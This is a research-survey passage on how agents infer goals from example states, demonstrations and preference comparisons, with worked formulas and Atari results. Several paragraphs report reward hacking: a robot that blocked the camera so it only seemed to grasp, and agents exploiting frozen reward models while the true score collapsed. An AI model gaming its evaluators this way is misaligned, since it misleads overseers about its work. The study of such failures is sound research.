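Comparisons with errors reveal more than perfect ones because the error rate shows how large the difference between two clips is. A perfect judge would always pick the better clip, however small the difference. Under the standard formula for such errors, a person who prefers one clip 99 times out of 100 sees a difference of about 4.6 units between them, and a person who prefers it 55 times out of 100 sees a difference of about 0.2. This works only if people's errors follow the formula, and Skalse and colleagues say that the assumptions behind such models are unlikely to hold perfectly.

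They conclude that most of the ambiguity in these kinds of evidence is harmless if the agent only has to play optimally in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes involve chance, because weighing a gamble requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, and a ranking doesn't show that.

Skalse and colleagues' method applies directly to sets of good states, though they don't analyse this case. Any two reward functions that make the same states good produce the same pointers. The safe and risky shots show that such functions can require different play, so the ambiguity in a set of good states can do harm even within one game. A recording of a perfect player is better evidence in this respect.

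Their guarantees also no longer hold when the environment changes. Suppose a move has two equally likely outcomes. A reward of 0 for both has the same average as a reward of +10 for one and −10 for the other, so we can't tell from the player's behaviour which is correct. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely in a new version of the game, the first reward still averages 0, but the second averages +8. Skalse and colleagues prove that if enough of the odds change, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained in the new environment. They suggest combining evidence from several environments, which for our test would mean taking good states from several versions of the game.

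### What a single unlabelled state can reveal

A state can be informative even when no experimenter has labelled it as good, provided that a person has been acting on the world. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. They infer a person's reward function from one state, s₀, the state the robot finds when it is switched on.

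The likelihood adds up all the ways in which that state could have come about:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past ending in s₀ | θ)

Here θ stands for the weights in the person's reward function, such as how much she dislikes broken vases. At every step, the probability of each past is multiplied by the chance that a person with those weights would have acted as she did and by the chance that the world would have responded as it did. In this model, she chooses almost at random between options of similar worth and almost always picks an option that is much better than the others.

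In one of their grid worlds, a woman, Alice, has walked through a room with a vase in the middle. She then tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase. Suppose that six of her ten equally short routes would have broken it. The vase then had a 40% chance of surviving if she didn't care about it, and would almost certainly have survived if she did. If we start from even odds that she cares, seeing the vase intact raises the probability to about 71%. In the actual experiment, the algorithm gave broken vases a negative reward and the robot walked around the vase.

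The method can also infer a task. In another grid world, the robot had no instructions and found two apples in a basket near some trees. It inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket, so it picked more.

A third room shows that an intact vase is evidence about Alice's wishes only if she might have broken it. The vase stood far from any sensible route of hers, so the robot learned nothing from its survival and broke it on the way to its own goal. When the researchers withheld Alice's starting point, the algorithm had to consider routes on which she might have hit the vase, and the robot avoided it. The inference also depends on how long Alice has been at work. Two apples suggest that she wants apples if only a few steps have passed, but that she hardly cares about them if a hundred have.

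A reasoner could learn from an unlabelled Breakout screen in the same way. Random play would be unlikely to leave a wall with a narrow tunnel at one edge and the rest intact, so the reasoner could infer something about the player from such a wall. But it would need to know how skilled the player was and how long the game had lasted. Shah and colleagues gave their algorithm full knowledge of how the world works and a hand-written list of features that might matter, and they call these assumptions unrealistic.

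### How much do people already know?

The Bayesian example also relied on a short, hand-written list of sensible hypotheses. A game with 100 states has 2¹⁰⁰ possible good sets, about 10³⁰. If the reasoner gave them all equal priors, it would never generalise, because the size principle would favour the set containing only the three examples, whose likelihood is 1/27 against 1/64 for "no bricks left". It needs a prior that favours sets whose members have something in common. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) explains in these terms how a child can learn a word from one or a few examples, by combining them with prior knowledge of what words plausibly mean.

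Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge people bring to a new game. They built a platform game with ladders, spikes and an angry pink enemy, which the player wins by taking a key and then reaching a door. The versions in the table have the same layout and rules and differ only in their graphics. For each version, the researchers recruited 120 people online and asked them to finish as quickly as possible, without explaining the goal.

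| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original graphics | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the enemy and spikes for the key | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 | 14.8 |
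| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues removed | about 20 | about 40 |

In the last version, so many players gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

The experiment gave players no pointers, so it tests how far prior knowledge alone can supply a goal. The times reflect both the "What?" and the "How?", since a player who can't recognise a ladder is slow even if the goal is obvious. The order in which players visited the key and the door is a better indication of goal inference. With the original graphics, nearly everyone reached the key first, but with plain blocks only 42 of 120 did. Players evidently inferred from the pictures that the key came before the door. A set of screenshots can't convey an order-dependent goal like this.

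The altered graphics might have been harder to look at. To check, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller game with similar changes. The agent had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders, and most of the changes made no significant difference to it. It slowed down only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, needing nearly twice as many steps. The researchers attribute this to the design of its neural network, which treats similar patterns similarly. In an earlier comparison on a simple game of this type, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about 4 million.

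Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, Dubey and colleagues placed a robot and a princess on the screen and hid rewards in the empty space around them. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

In ordinary Breakout, the score rewards what people would expect it to, so an agent with human-like expectations could clear the wall without using the examples. An experimenter could check for this with a version in which every broken brick lowers the score. The good screens would then show a nearly whole wall, and an agent that still cleared it would be following its expectations instead of the examples.

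## Can agents learn what to do from example states alone?

The ideal reasoner in the previous section knew every state of the game and started with a short list of sensible goals. A neural network that learns from screenshots has neither advantage, so its results depend on what it is trained to do with the examples.

Suppose an experimenter shows an agent a Breakout screen with three bricks remaining, the paddle on the left and the ball in the middle. The agent could try to reproduce that screen, including the positions of the paddle and ball, which researchers call goal reaching. It could instead try to infer why the screen is good and aim for any state that is good for the same reason, such as one with two bricks remaining and the paddle on the right. Only the second approach is value learning, because an agent that reproduces the screen learns how to reach states in the game but not what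 the experimenter wanted.

The two tasks are easy to confuse because the same behaviour can succeed at both. If the example shows a cleared wall, an agent that reproduces it also wins the game. The tasks require different behaviour when the example contains details that don't matter, or when the agent can't reach that exact state.

### Reproducing a screen

Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, trained agents to reach goal screens without any reward from the game. Their system, DISCERN, uses two neural networks. The first, the policy, receives a goal screen and has 50 moves to reach it. The second uses only the policy's final screen to identify the real goal among five candidates, four of which are decoys. The policy is trained to reach final screens that let the second network identify the goal correctly.

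To make its guess, the second network converts each screen into 32 numbers and measures how similar two screens are on a scale from −1 to 1. The probability that it assigns to the real goal is

P(goal) = exp(5 × similarity to goal) / sum of exp(5 × similarity) over all five screens

If the final screen has a similarity of 0.9 to the goal and 0.1 to each decoy, this probability is about 93%, and training adjusts the 32 numbers to raise it. The policy receives a reward only after the last move. The reward equals the final screen's similarity to the goal, 0.9 here, or zero if that similarity is negative.

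The method comes from information theory. The researchers want to maximise the mutual information between the goal g and the final state s, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

I(g, s) = H(g) + E[log P(g | s)]

H(g) measures how varied the goals are and doesn't depend on how the agent plays, so the agent can raise the mutual information only through the other term. The true P(g | s) is unknown, but replacing it with the second network's predictions gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The bound rises when the predictions improve or when the final screens make the goal easier to identify.

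The training goals come from a store of 1,024 screens the agent saw during its own play. No person chose them, so they carry no information about which states are good. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent can learn how to reach a given goal, without testing whether it can work out what the goal should be.

Warde-Farley and colleagues tested DISCERN on Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge. They counted a goal as reached if the submarine or the player's character finished within 10% of the playable area, both horizontally and vertically, from its position in the goal screen. DISCERN reached a large fraction of the goals in both games. None of the agents trained with three alternative rewards reached them reliably. One reward compared the final screen with the goal screen pixel by pixel, one compared compressed versions of the screens, and one used a network trained to tell matching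 pairs of screens from mismatched ones. The researchers suspect that these rewards depended too much on how alike the screens looked overall.

DISCERN also learns from hindsight. In a quarter of its training attempts, it replaces the goal with a screen the agent saw at the end of the attempt and gives the full reward of 1. An agent trained only with hindsight reached 12% of the goals in Seaquest and 11.4% in Montezuma's Revenge, about as many as random play. An agent trained with the learned reward but no hindsight reached 11.4% in Seaquest and 8% in Montezuma's Revenge. So DISCERN needed both hindsight and the learned reward. The success rule is also loose enough that random play satisfies it about one time in nine.

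In Seaquest, the agent matched the submarine's position and ignored the fish. The agent can't steer the fish, so their final positions don't help the guessing network identify which goal the agent received. The network therefore learns a measure of similarity that depends on the things the agent can control.

That makes sense for goal reaching, since an agent that waited for every fish to be in the right place would almost never succeed. But what an agent can control is a poor guide to what a person cares about. In Seaquest, shooting fish earns points, yet DISCERN would treat two screens as nearly the same if the submarine was in the same place in both, even if the player had just shot three fish in one of them.

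### Planning a route to the screen

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2020), in *Planning from Pixels Using Inverse Dynamics Models*, used planning to reach goals. An inverse dynamics model takes a starting screen and a final screen and predicts the moves in between, whereas most models of a game predict the next screen from the player's move. The agent can learn this from any play, because every stretch of play shows one way to get from its first screen to its last.

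The route that most often led an agent to a goal may be the one it tried most, rather than the best one. Paster and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to roll a 1 and can choose a fair die or a loaded die that always lands on 1. Suppose the agent has rolled the fair die 95% of the time. About 76% of its 1s then came from the fair die, so copying what worked before would usually mean choosing the wrong die. Dividing each die's share of the 1s by how often the agent chose it corrects for this. The fair die scores 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.8 and the loaded die scores 0.24 / 0.05 = 4.8, which matches the loaded die's sixfold advantage in rolling a 1.

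Their system, GLAMOR, scores a sequence of k moves in the same way:

score = γᵏ × P(moves | start, goal) / P(moves | start)

The factor γᵏ favours short routes. The agent samples many sequences, makes the first move of the best one, and plans again from the new screen.

The researchers tested GLAMOR on 14 Atari games with 30 goal screens per game. Each attempt lasted at most 50 steps of four frames, a little over three seconds of play. An attempt succeeded if the objects' final positions differed from those in the goal screen by no more than 10% of the objects' range. The table gives success rates after 500,000 training steps for five of the games and the average over all 14. GCSL, an earlier method, imitates the moves that previously led to each goal, without correcting for habit.

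| Game | GLAMOR | DISCERN | GCSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 12% | 2% | 4% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 13% | 3% | 30% |
| Pong | 44% | 21% | 28% |
| Q*bert | 83% | 26% | 56% |
| Seaquest | 57% | 4% | 48% |
| Average of 14 games | 34% | 8% | 29% |

The DISCERN column understates what that method can do. Paster and colleagues had to rebuild it without the original code, and they note that the original agents trained for 200 million steps, 400 times as many as theirs. GCSL is the fairer comparison, and GLAMOR beat it in ten games but lost in four, including Montezuma's Revenge. This suggests that an agent can do fairly well by imitating its own past behavior.

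GLAMOR also did well when all its training data came from random play. An agent can therefore learn much about how to reach goals before anyone gives it one. In a test of value learning, it could practise without reward and receive the good screens later. But GLAMOR reached only 12% of the Breakout goals after 500,000 steps, and each attempt lasted about three seconds, far less time than it takes to clear the wall.

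### Rewarding states that look like successes

To infer a goal from examples, an agent has to find what they have in common. The simplest method is to train a network, called a success classifier, to tell the example states from other states, and to use its output as the reward. The classifier can learn to use missing bricks, which help it identify the examples, and to ignore the paddle's position if that varies as much in the examples as in ordinary play.

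The classifier has learned from only two groups of states, so states that resemble neither group may score highly by accident, like the grids with no goal block in the experiment described earlier. An agent that maximises the classifier's output will seek out these states.

A common remedy is to keep retraining the classifier, using the agent's latest states as examples of failure. When the agent starts to exploit one of the classifier's mistakes, the states involved enter the training data as failures, and their reward falls.

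*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) used this remedy in a grid world where an agent moves coloured blocks. Each example pairs an instruction, such as one to put a red circle above a blue square, with a picture of a grid that satisfies it. The network didn't know what the words meant at the start, so it could use them to group the pictures but had to learn from the pictures what the words required.

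The classifier D estimates the probability that state s satisfies instruction c. Training minimises

L = −E[log D(c, g)] − E[log(1 − D(c, s))]

In the left-hand term, g is a goal state from the examples, and the term falls when the classifier accepts g. In the other term, s is a state from the agent's own play, and the term falls when the classifier rejects s. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever D is above one half, and 0 otherwise.

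Retraining the classifier creates a new problem as the agent improves. More of the agent's states satisfy the instruction, but the classifier still learns to reject them, so its accuracy drops and the agent gets worse. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore ranked the agent's states by the classifier's output, discarded the top 75% because some were probably successes, and treated only the bottom 25% as failures. When they discarded fewer states, the agent learned faster at first but began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps.

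Throwing out the highest-scoring states also removes any state that the classifier wrongly rewards, so the retraining could miss the mistakes it is meant to correct. That didn't happen much here, since the learned reward eventually agreed with the true one 99.5% of the time. It might be a bigger problem in a game where more strange states are possible.

The main experiment used 990 instructions about how objects should be placed relative to each other. The researchers programmed the true reward to grade the agent, which succeeded in 99.5% of its attempts. The agent learned more easily from its inferred reward than an agent using the same algorithm did from the true reward. The researchers suggest that the classifier accepted too many states as correct early in training, which rewarded the agent for getting close. An agent with the true reward and an additional prediction task reached 99.9%.

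"Above" could mean anywhere higher on the grid or directly above. The agent also learned from the example pictures that the researchers meant directly above. It did equally well on instructions held out of training, so it hadn't just memorised what each one required.

However, it needed many examples. It succeeded 60% of the time with 8,000, and the best results took more than 100,000, or about 100 per instruction. Learning one goal in isolation could take more than 100 examples, because the network can apply what it learns from one instruction's examples to other instructions that share some of its words.

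In another test, the researchers made all the red squares immovable after training. Success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. They then trained the agent further, using the unchanged classifier as its reward, and success rose to 69.3%. The agent's old routes no longer worked, but the classifier still recognized the goals well enough to help the agent find new routes.

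In a harder task, the agent had to build shapes such as a circle or an L, in any position and orientation. The researchers wrote no reward for this task and judged 200 final grids by eye. They chose the best of ten training runs by the learned reward rather than their own judgements, so the choice used no information about the true goal. The agent built the right shape 92% of the time with four blocks on the grid, but only 24% of the time with eight. According to Bahdanau and colleagues, it usually tried to build the right shape, but other blocks got in its way. If so, it understood the goal but lacked the skill to reach it. Testing the classifier on finished shapes in eight-block grids would check this more directly.

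### Putting the examples in place of the reward

A success classifier scores only the current state. If it was trained on screens of cleared walls, it could give a low reward to a screen where the ball is bouncing above a wall with ten bricks left, even though that state has high value. The agent must then learn the state's value by ordinary reinforcement learning. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) combines these two stages in a method called recursive classification, which learns values directly by training the classifier to estimate whether success will follow.

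Let p(s) be the probability that state s counts as a success. Let F(s, a) be the discounted probability of success if the agent makes move a in state s and then follows its policy through states s₁, s₂ and so on:

F(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[p(s) + γp(s₁) + γ²p(s₂) + …]

The factor 1 − γ keeps the result between 0 and 1. We can think of F as the chance of finding the game in a successful state at a random future moment, when nearer moments are more likely. Everything after p(s) is γ times the same sum starting one step later, so

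F(s, a) = (1 − γ)p(s) + γE[F(s′, a′)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and move. This equation has the form of the Bellman equation, which most reinforcement learning relies on. In the Bellman equation, the value now is the reward now plus the discounted value of what comes next. Here the term (1 − γ)p(s) takes the place of the reward.

The agent doesn't know p(s), since it has only a collection of successful states. Eysenbach and colleagues get around this by training a classifier C(s, a) on three kinds of weighted data:

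- Success examples count as positive, with weight 1 − γ.
- States from the agent's own play count as negative, with weight 1.
- The same states from its play also count as positive, with weight γw, where w is the classifier's own current odds of success, C / (1 − C), at the next step.

A fully trained classifier's odds equal the positive weight divided by the negative weight. If success examples turn up in proportion to p(s), then apart from a constant that doesn't affect which move is best,

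C / (1 − C) = (1 − γ)p(s) + γE[C′ / (1 − C′)]

where C′ is the classifier's output at the next step. This is the equation for F again, with the odds in place of F. The examples have supplied the reward term without anyone having to estimate p(s).

Suppose a cleared wall is the only success, the game stays in that state once it gets there, and γ is 0.99. The odds at the cleared wall are 0.01 + 0.99 × 1 = 1. One step earlier they are 0.99, and ten steps earlier about 0.90. If the last shot has an even chance of hitting the brick and a miss ends the game, the odds before it are half as large. The agent picks the moves with the highest C, so it works back from the examples to states that lead to them. The researchers prove that this process converges in games small enough to store a separate entry for every state and move.

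The proof for recursive classification assumes that the person who produced the examples visited each state as often as the agent does. It needs this assumption because the examples don't show how many attempts were made. Suppose that 40 of the experimenter's 50 good screens show the ball going through a tunnel on the left of the wall, and 10 show it going through one on the right. If the player tried the left 400 times and the right only 20 times, the right had the higher success rate, 50% against 10%, even though the left appears in more examples. Eysenbach and colleagues say that earlier methods made the same assumption without stating it.

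The examples an agent finds easiest to reach might be the least reliable, so an agent that prepares for the worst case should try to reach many of the examples. Recursive classification tends to produce this behavior when the agent keeps collecting new data, because a success state that it visits often also gains negative weight, which makes the other examples look better by comparison. In a small navigation test with two groups of success points, an agent with fixed data went straight to the nearer group, while one that kept collecting data visited both.

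In the main experiments on recursive classification, as in the proposed Atari test, the agent saw only success examples, and the researchers kept the true reward for grading. But the tasks involved simulated robot arms and hands, and none of the tests used an Atari game. In seven tasks, such as opening a drawer or hammering a nail, the agent received 200 successful states as lists of positions and other measurements rather than images. Recursive classification beat every alternative on all seven, including several methods that learn a separate reward. No other method made any progress on hammering or on moving an object between bins. Far fewer examples were enough for some tasks, about 20 for pushing an object and one for opening a drawer.

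These examples showed more than the outcome. In the drawer task, for instance, every example showed the gripper touching the handle, which is a strong hint about how to open the drawer. For the task of clearing an object off a table, the researchers made the examples by deleting the object from the simulation. An experimenter could create examples of cleared walls in Breakout the same way, without having to play well enough to clear them.

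One task that used images comes closer to inferring a goal. The robot had to reach for an object whose size changed from one attempt to the next. It couldn't change the size, so it couldn't reproduce any of the example images exactly. It still learned to reach the object, so it must have learned something more general than a particular image. The goal was very simple, though, and the other methods also made some progress on it. When the researchers tried image versions of the seven harder tasks, every method failed, including their own. They suspect the difficulty lies in learning values from images, a problem that would also affect Atari screenshots, so object lists would be a more promising place to start.

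The choice of examples mattered a great deal. Recursive classification failed when the researchers replaced the successful outcomes with states from all stages of expert demonstrations. Many good moments in a video game are also intermediate states. The method treats each example as a success in itself and counts every step spent in such a state as a gain. If the examples showed the ball above the wall, an agent that optimised this objective well should try to keep the ball there, as it would with the per-step bonus from the previous section.

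### What newer methods add

Recent work in robotics has developed these ideas, but it usually gives the agent more information about the goal. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), the closest to recursive classification, defines the reward at each moment as the probability that the robot's current attempt will succeed, and learns it by working backwards one step at a time. But each attempt is labeled as a success or a failure when it ends. In Breakout, this would be like telling the agent after every game whether it had won.

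*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) also keeps a reward for the final outcome, and adds a bonus for staying close to earlier successful attempts and away from failed ones. The bonus speeds up learning, and in environments without randomness it provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The outcome reward already gives the agent the goal, so the experiments measure how quickly the agent learns to achieve it.

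*GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) starts from a sentence describing the task and uses a pretrained model that handles both text and images to find an example of the goal state. The model compares pairs of screens from the agent's play and judges which is closer to the goal. A chess-style rating system combines these judgements, so a few mistakes do little harm, and the agent then trains to reach the top-rated screen. On seven control and robot-arm tasks, GoalLadder succeeded about 95% of the time on average, compared with about 45% for the best competing method.

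In GoalLadder, the pretrained model infers the goal from the sentence, and the agent only has to reach a goal screen. But the agent's reward is based on the distance between compressed versions of its current screen and the goal screen. Warde-Farley and colleagues found that a similar reward failed in Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, so GoalLadder may need a different measure of distance for busy Atari screens.

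None of these studies gives an agent examples of good Atari screens, hides the score and grades the agent by it. The nearest experiment would be to run recursive classification on object lists from Breakout, but choosing the examples would be awkward. Examples of cleared walls alone would give little guidance to an agent that never gets close to clearing one, as the previous section explained. Adding screens with a few bricks left would make success easier to reach, but the agent would have no reason to break the last brick.

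## Do demonstrations and human comparisons convey the goal better?

Human comparisons can give an agent a reason to break the last brick, which example screens alone may not. If a person prefers a clip in which the last brick breaks to one in which the ball keeps missing it, the agent learns that the two situations aren't equally good. A demonstration adds the states a player passed through on the way to a good one, and usually the player's moves.

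Expert demonstrations can improve an agent's play even if the agent learns nothing about the goal from them. In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning with Expert State Sequences*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave agents pairs of consecutive screens from expert play in eight Atari games. The pairs didn't include the expert's moves, so the system inferred them from the agent's own experience of how moves change the screen. These agents learned faster than agents without the expert's screens, but they also received the true reward throughout, so they didn't have to infer the goal from the expert's play.

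### Working backwards from expert play

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain the demonstrated play. Tucker and colleagues tried an adversarial version on Atari games, which trains two networks against each other. The policy chooses moves, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given move came from the expert:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)]

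Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy makes move a in state s, and f is the learned reward. Suppose the policy makes a move 20% of the time and exp(f) is 0.8. Then D is 0.8, so the discriminator attributes the move to the expert. Training the policy to maximise f leads it to make the move more often. Once the policy makes the move 80% of the time, D falls to 0.5 and the discriminator can no longer tell the policy from the expert.

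The demonstrations were eight games played by an expert agent trained on the true score. Tucker and colleagues don't mention masking the score display, so the networks' input may have included it. Even so, the basic version never beat random play on Atari. An improved version scored some points in Enduro, where random play scores zero and the expert scored over 400. It had learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but it kept hitting other cars. It nearly matched the expert only in Catcher, a much simpler game of catching falling blocks.

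*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) cites this work as showing that such methods fail on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. That slightly understates the Enduro result, but the gap to the expert was large.

Tucker and colleagues give several reasons why Atari is hard for this method. Four stacked frames contain 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for a challenging simulated robot. With so few demonstrations, the discriminator can memorise the expert's particular screens. It then rejects everything the policy does, so the reward no longer distinguishes better play from worse. Training the discriminator on a larger sample of the policy's play, including play from earlier in training, helped most.

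Atari rewards also change abruptly, since a shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing. An expert may dodge an obstacle to the left in one game and to the right in another, and a network that scores both moves similarly can produce a policy that goes a little way in each direction and crashes. These problems with training the networks would arise even if the demonstrations identified the goal perfectly.

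Later methods have done better. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports scores in Pong and Space Invaders that are competitive with those of a leading imitation method, and its method also estimates how uncertain the inferred reward is. The demonstrator was again a trained agent, with random errors that follow the pattern such methods usually assume, but human errors may not follow that pattern.

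*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) trained agents on an imitation reward plus a bonus for exploring. The agents outscored the expert in all six Atari games tested, averaging 5.33 times the expert's score. The bonus makes this result harder to interpret, because in many games seeking out new screens raises the score, whatever the agent has inferred about the goal.

### Asking people which clip is better

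An expert's moves are only indirect evidence of what the expert wants. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people directly. A person watches two clips of the agent's play, each under two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie, or says they can't tell. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a reward to each moment of play. If R_A and R_B are its total rewards for the two clips, the probability that the person prefers clip A is

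P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

Suppose the agent breaks a brick in clip A and loses the ball in clip B, and the reward model gives them totals of 1.5 and −0.5. The formula depends only on the difference, 2, and gives a probability of about 88% that the person prefers A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's actual choice. This penalty is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if they chose B, so a surprising choice changes the reward model much more. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 88% to 84% and stops a few careless answers from distorting the rewards.

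The agent trains on rewards predicted by the reward model, which keeps updating as people compare clips of the agent's latest play. In the Atari experiments, the researchers covered the score with a black rectangle and hid the signals for losing a life and ending a game. The comparisons came from contractors or from a program that always preferred the clip with more points.

The contractors played each game for five minutes and received a short guide to good play, so they did not have to work out the goal themselves. For Breakout, the instructions were to hit the ball, break the blocks and not let the ball fall. The agent never saw the guide and had to infer the goal from the contractors' choices. But those choices reflected the researchers' description of the game more than the contractors' own wishes.

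Agents trained on labels computed from the score came close to matching an agent trained on the true reward in Beam Rider and Pong, and also in Seaquest and Q\*bert, though more slowly. They improved in Space Invaders and Breakout but never caught up, reaching at most about 50 points in Breakout. The contractors' 5,500 comparisons per game usually worked about as well as computed labels or slightly worse, though the researchers trained only one agent per game on human labels. In Q\*bert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that people found the short clips confusing.

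In Enduro, human labels worked better than the true reward with the same kind of algorithm. An agent that explores at random seldom passes a car, so it learns little from the score, but the contractors also rewarded it for catching up. Another agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons by the researchers themselves. This is better evidence that comparisons can convey a goal, because neither the game's score nor ordinary expectations about racing would have led the agent to drive that way.

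Christiano and colleagues also compared clips with single frames in simulated robot tasks. People took nearly as long to compare two frames as two clips, and the agent would have needed many more frame comparisons to do as well as it did with clips. This suggests that single frames convey a goal inefficiently, at least for tasks that depend on movement.

Clips also have a weakness, because people can judge only what they see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to grasp the object.

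### Adding demonstrations to comparisons

Comparisons give an agent little guidance if it never does anything worth preferring. Ibarz and colleagues therefore started their agents in nine games with demonstrations from an expert game tester, who had played each game three to nine times. The agent first imitated the tester, then trained on a reward model learned from comparisons, while part of its training still favoured the tester's moves. The researchers again blacked out the score and hid the ends of lives and games. A program made most of the comparisons using the true score, and contractors made the rest in separate runs.

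Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons. The table gives scores for agents trained with 6,800 computed labels, plus automatic labels that ranked the tester's clips above the agent's early play. As in the earlier table of learned and true rewards, the last column doesn't subtract a random baseline.

| Game | Tester's average | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true reward | Learned ÷ true |
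|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 | 0.79 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 | 0.27 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 0.62 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 | 0.33 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 | 0.65 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 | (scores can be negative) |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 | 1.22 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 0.64 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 | 0.04 |

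Ibarz and colleagues call the results in Pong and Enduro superhuman, but the human standard in Pong was low, since the tester never won and lost by eight points on average. The comparison with agents trained on the true reward is more informative, although it puts agents trained on the learned reward at a disadvantage, because they received feedback on less than 1% of their experience.

Comparisons can lose information about the goal, as they do in Seaquest. The player earns much more for collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface than for shooting an enemy, but comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 and 100. Skalse and colleagues identified this ambiguity in error-free comparisons. Hiding the end of the game made the problem worse, because the agent gained more by staying underwater to shoot than it lost when its air ran out.

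The demonstrations mainly helped agents find rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents with comparisons alone made no progress because most pairs of clips contain no points, so the program labels them as ties. An agent that starts by imitating the tester reaches places where one clip is better than another. In Enduro, where the tester played relatively badly, the demonstrations held the agent back. The automatic labels also held the agent back in Breakout, because the tester never got the ball behind the wall.

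Agents trained on human labels scored about as well as agents trained on computed labels in most games and better in Beam Rider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Labeling mistakes explain only part of this shortfall. When Ibarz and colleagues introduced errors into the computed labels at the contractors' error rate of 5% to 10%, the agents' scores changed little in most games but fell significantly in Montezuma's Revenge.

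The other cause was that the contractors wanted something slightly different from the score. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the score ignores, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

A low score in these games therefore doesn't prove that the agent misread the people who taught it. The passive agent had learned a preference they really held, but the agent that dropped the ball had not, since the contractors had been instructed that losing the ball was bad.

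### When the reward model stops learning

In the experiments so far, people or a program kept labelling new clips while the agent trained. To see how much this mattered, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward models from their most successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. A finished reward model should make learning easier, but in no game did the new agents do significantly better than the originals. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. The reward model's total rose during training while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the model overrated. (A later section describes what they did.)

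Part of the explanation is that the labels apply to whole clips, so the reward model may learn roughly when points arrive without learning exactly which event earns them. If it gives some reward for approaching a treasure as well as for taking it, an agent could collect reward by approaching and retreating repeatedly until the game ends. With continuing feedback, the annotator sees clips of this behaviour and marks them as worse, and the reward model learns not to reward it.

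Christiano and colleagues found a similar problem when they collected all the labels at the start. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played the same rally over and over.

This matters for a test based on good states, because the experimenter would normally choose the examples before the agent starts to play. If the agent then chases states that merely resemble the examples, nobody corrects it. Letting the agent ask about new states during practice would help, but it would also give it more than pointers. However, fixed evidence does not always lead to a collapse of this kind, since the frozen reward models did not cause one in the other six games.

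### Ranking twelve bad games

Brown and colleagues deliberately used fixed evidence in their method, Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which starts with twelve games ranked from worst to best. T-REX looks for a reward function that explains why some games are better than others. If the better games have more broken bricks, then a game with more broken bricks than any of the twelve should be better still. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrator look nearly perfect, so it learns a bad goal from a bad demonstrator.

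The reward model trains with the same preference formula as before, on thousands of pairs of short clips cut from the ranked games. A clip counts as better if it comes from the higher-ranked game, even if nothing good happens in it. That clip always starts at least as far into its game as the other clip does. Brown and colleagues found that this timing rule improved the results, probably in part because it encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses. The rule also adds an assumption about the goal that isn't in the ranking.

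Agents at different stages of training on the true score played the games, and the main experiments also used that score to rank them. The researchers masked the score and the number of lives, and they did not give T-REX the agents' moves. In a further experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were given a brief description of the goal, watched pairs of games and chose the better game in each pair. The accuracy column shows how often their majority choice agreed with the score.

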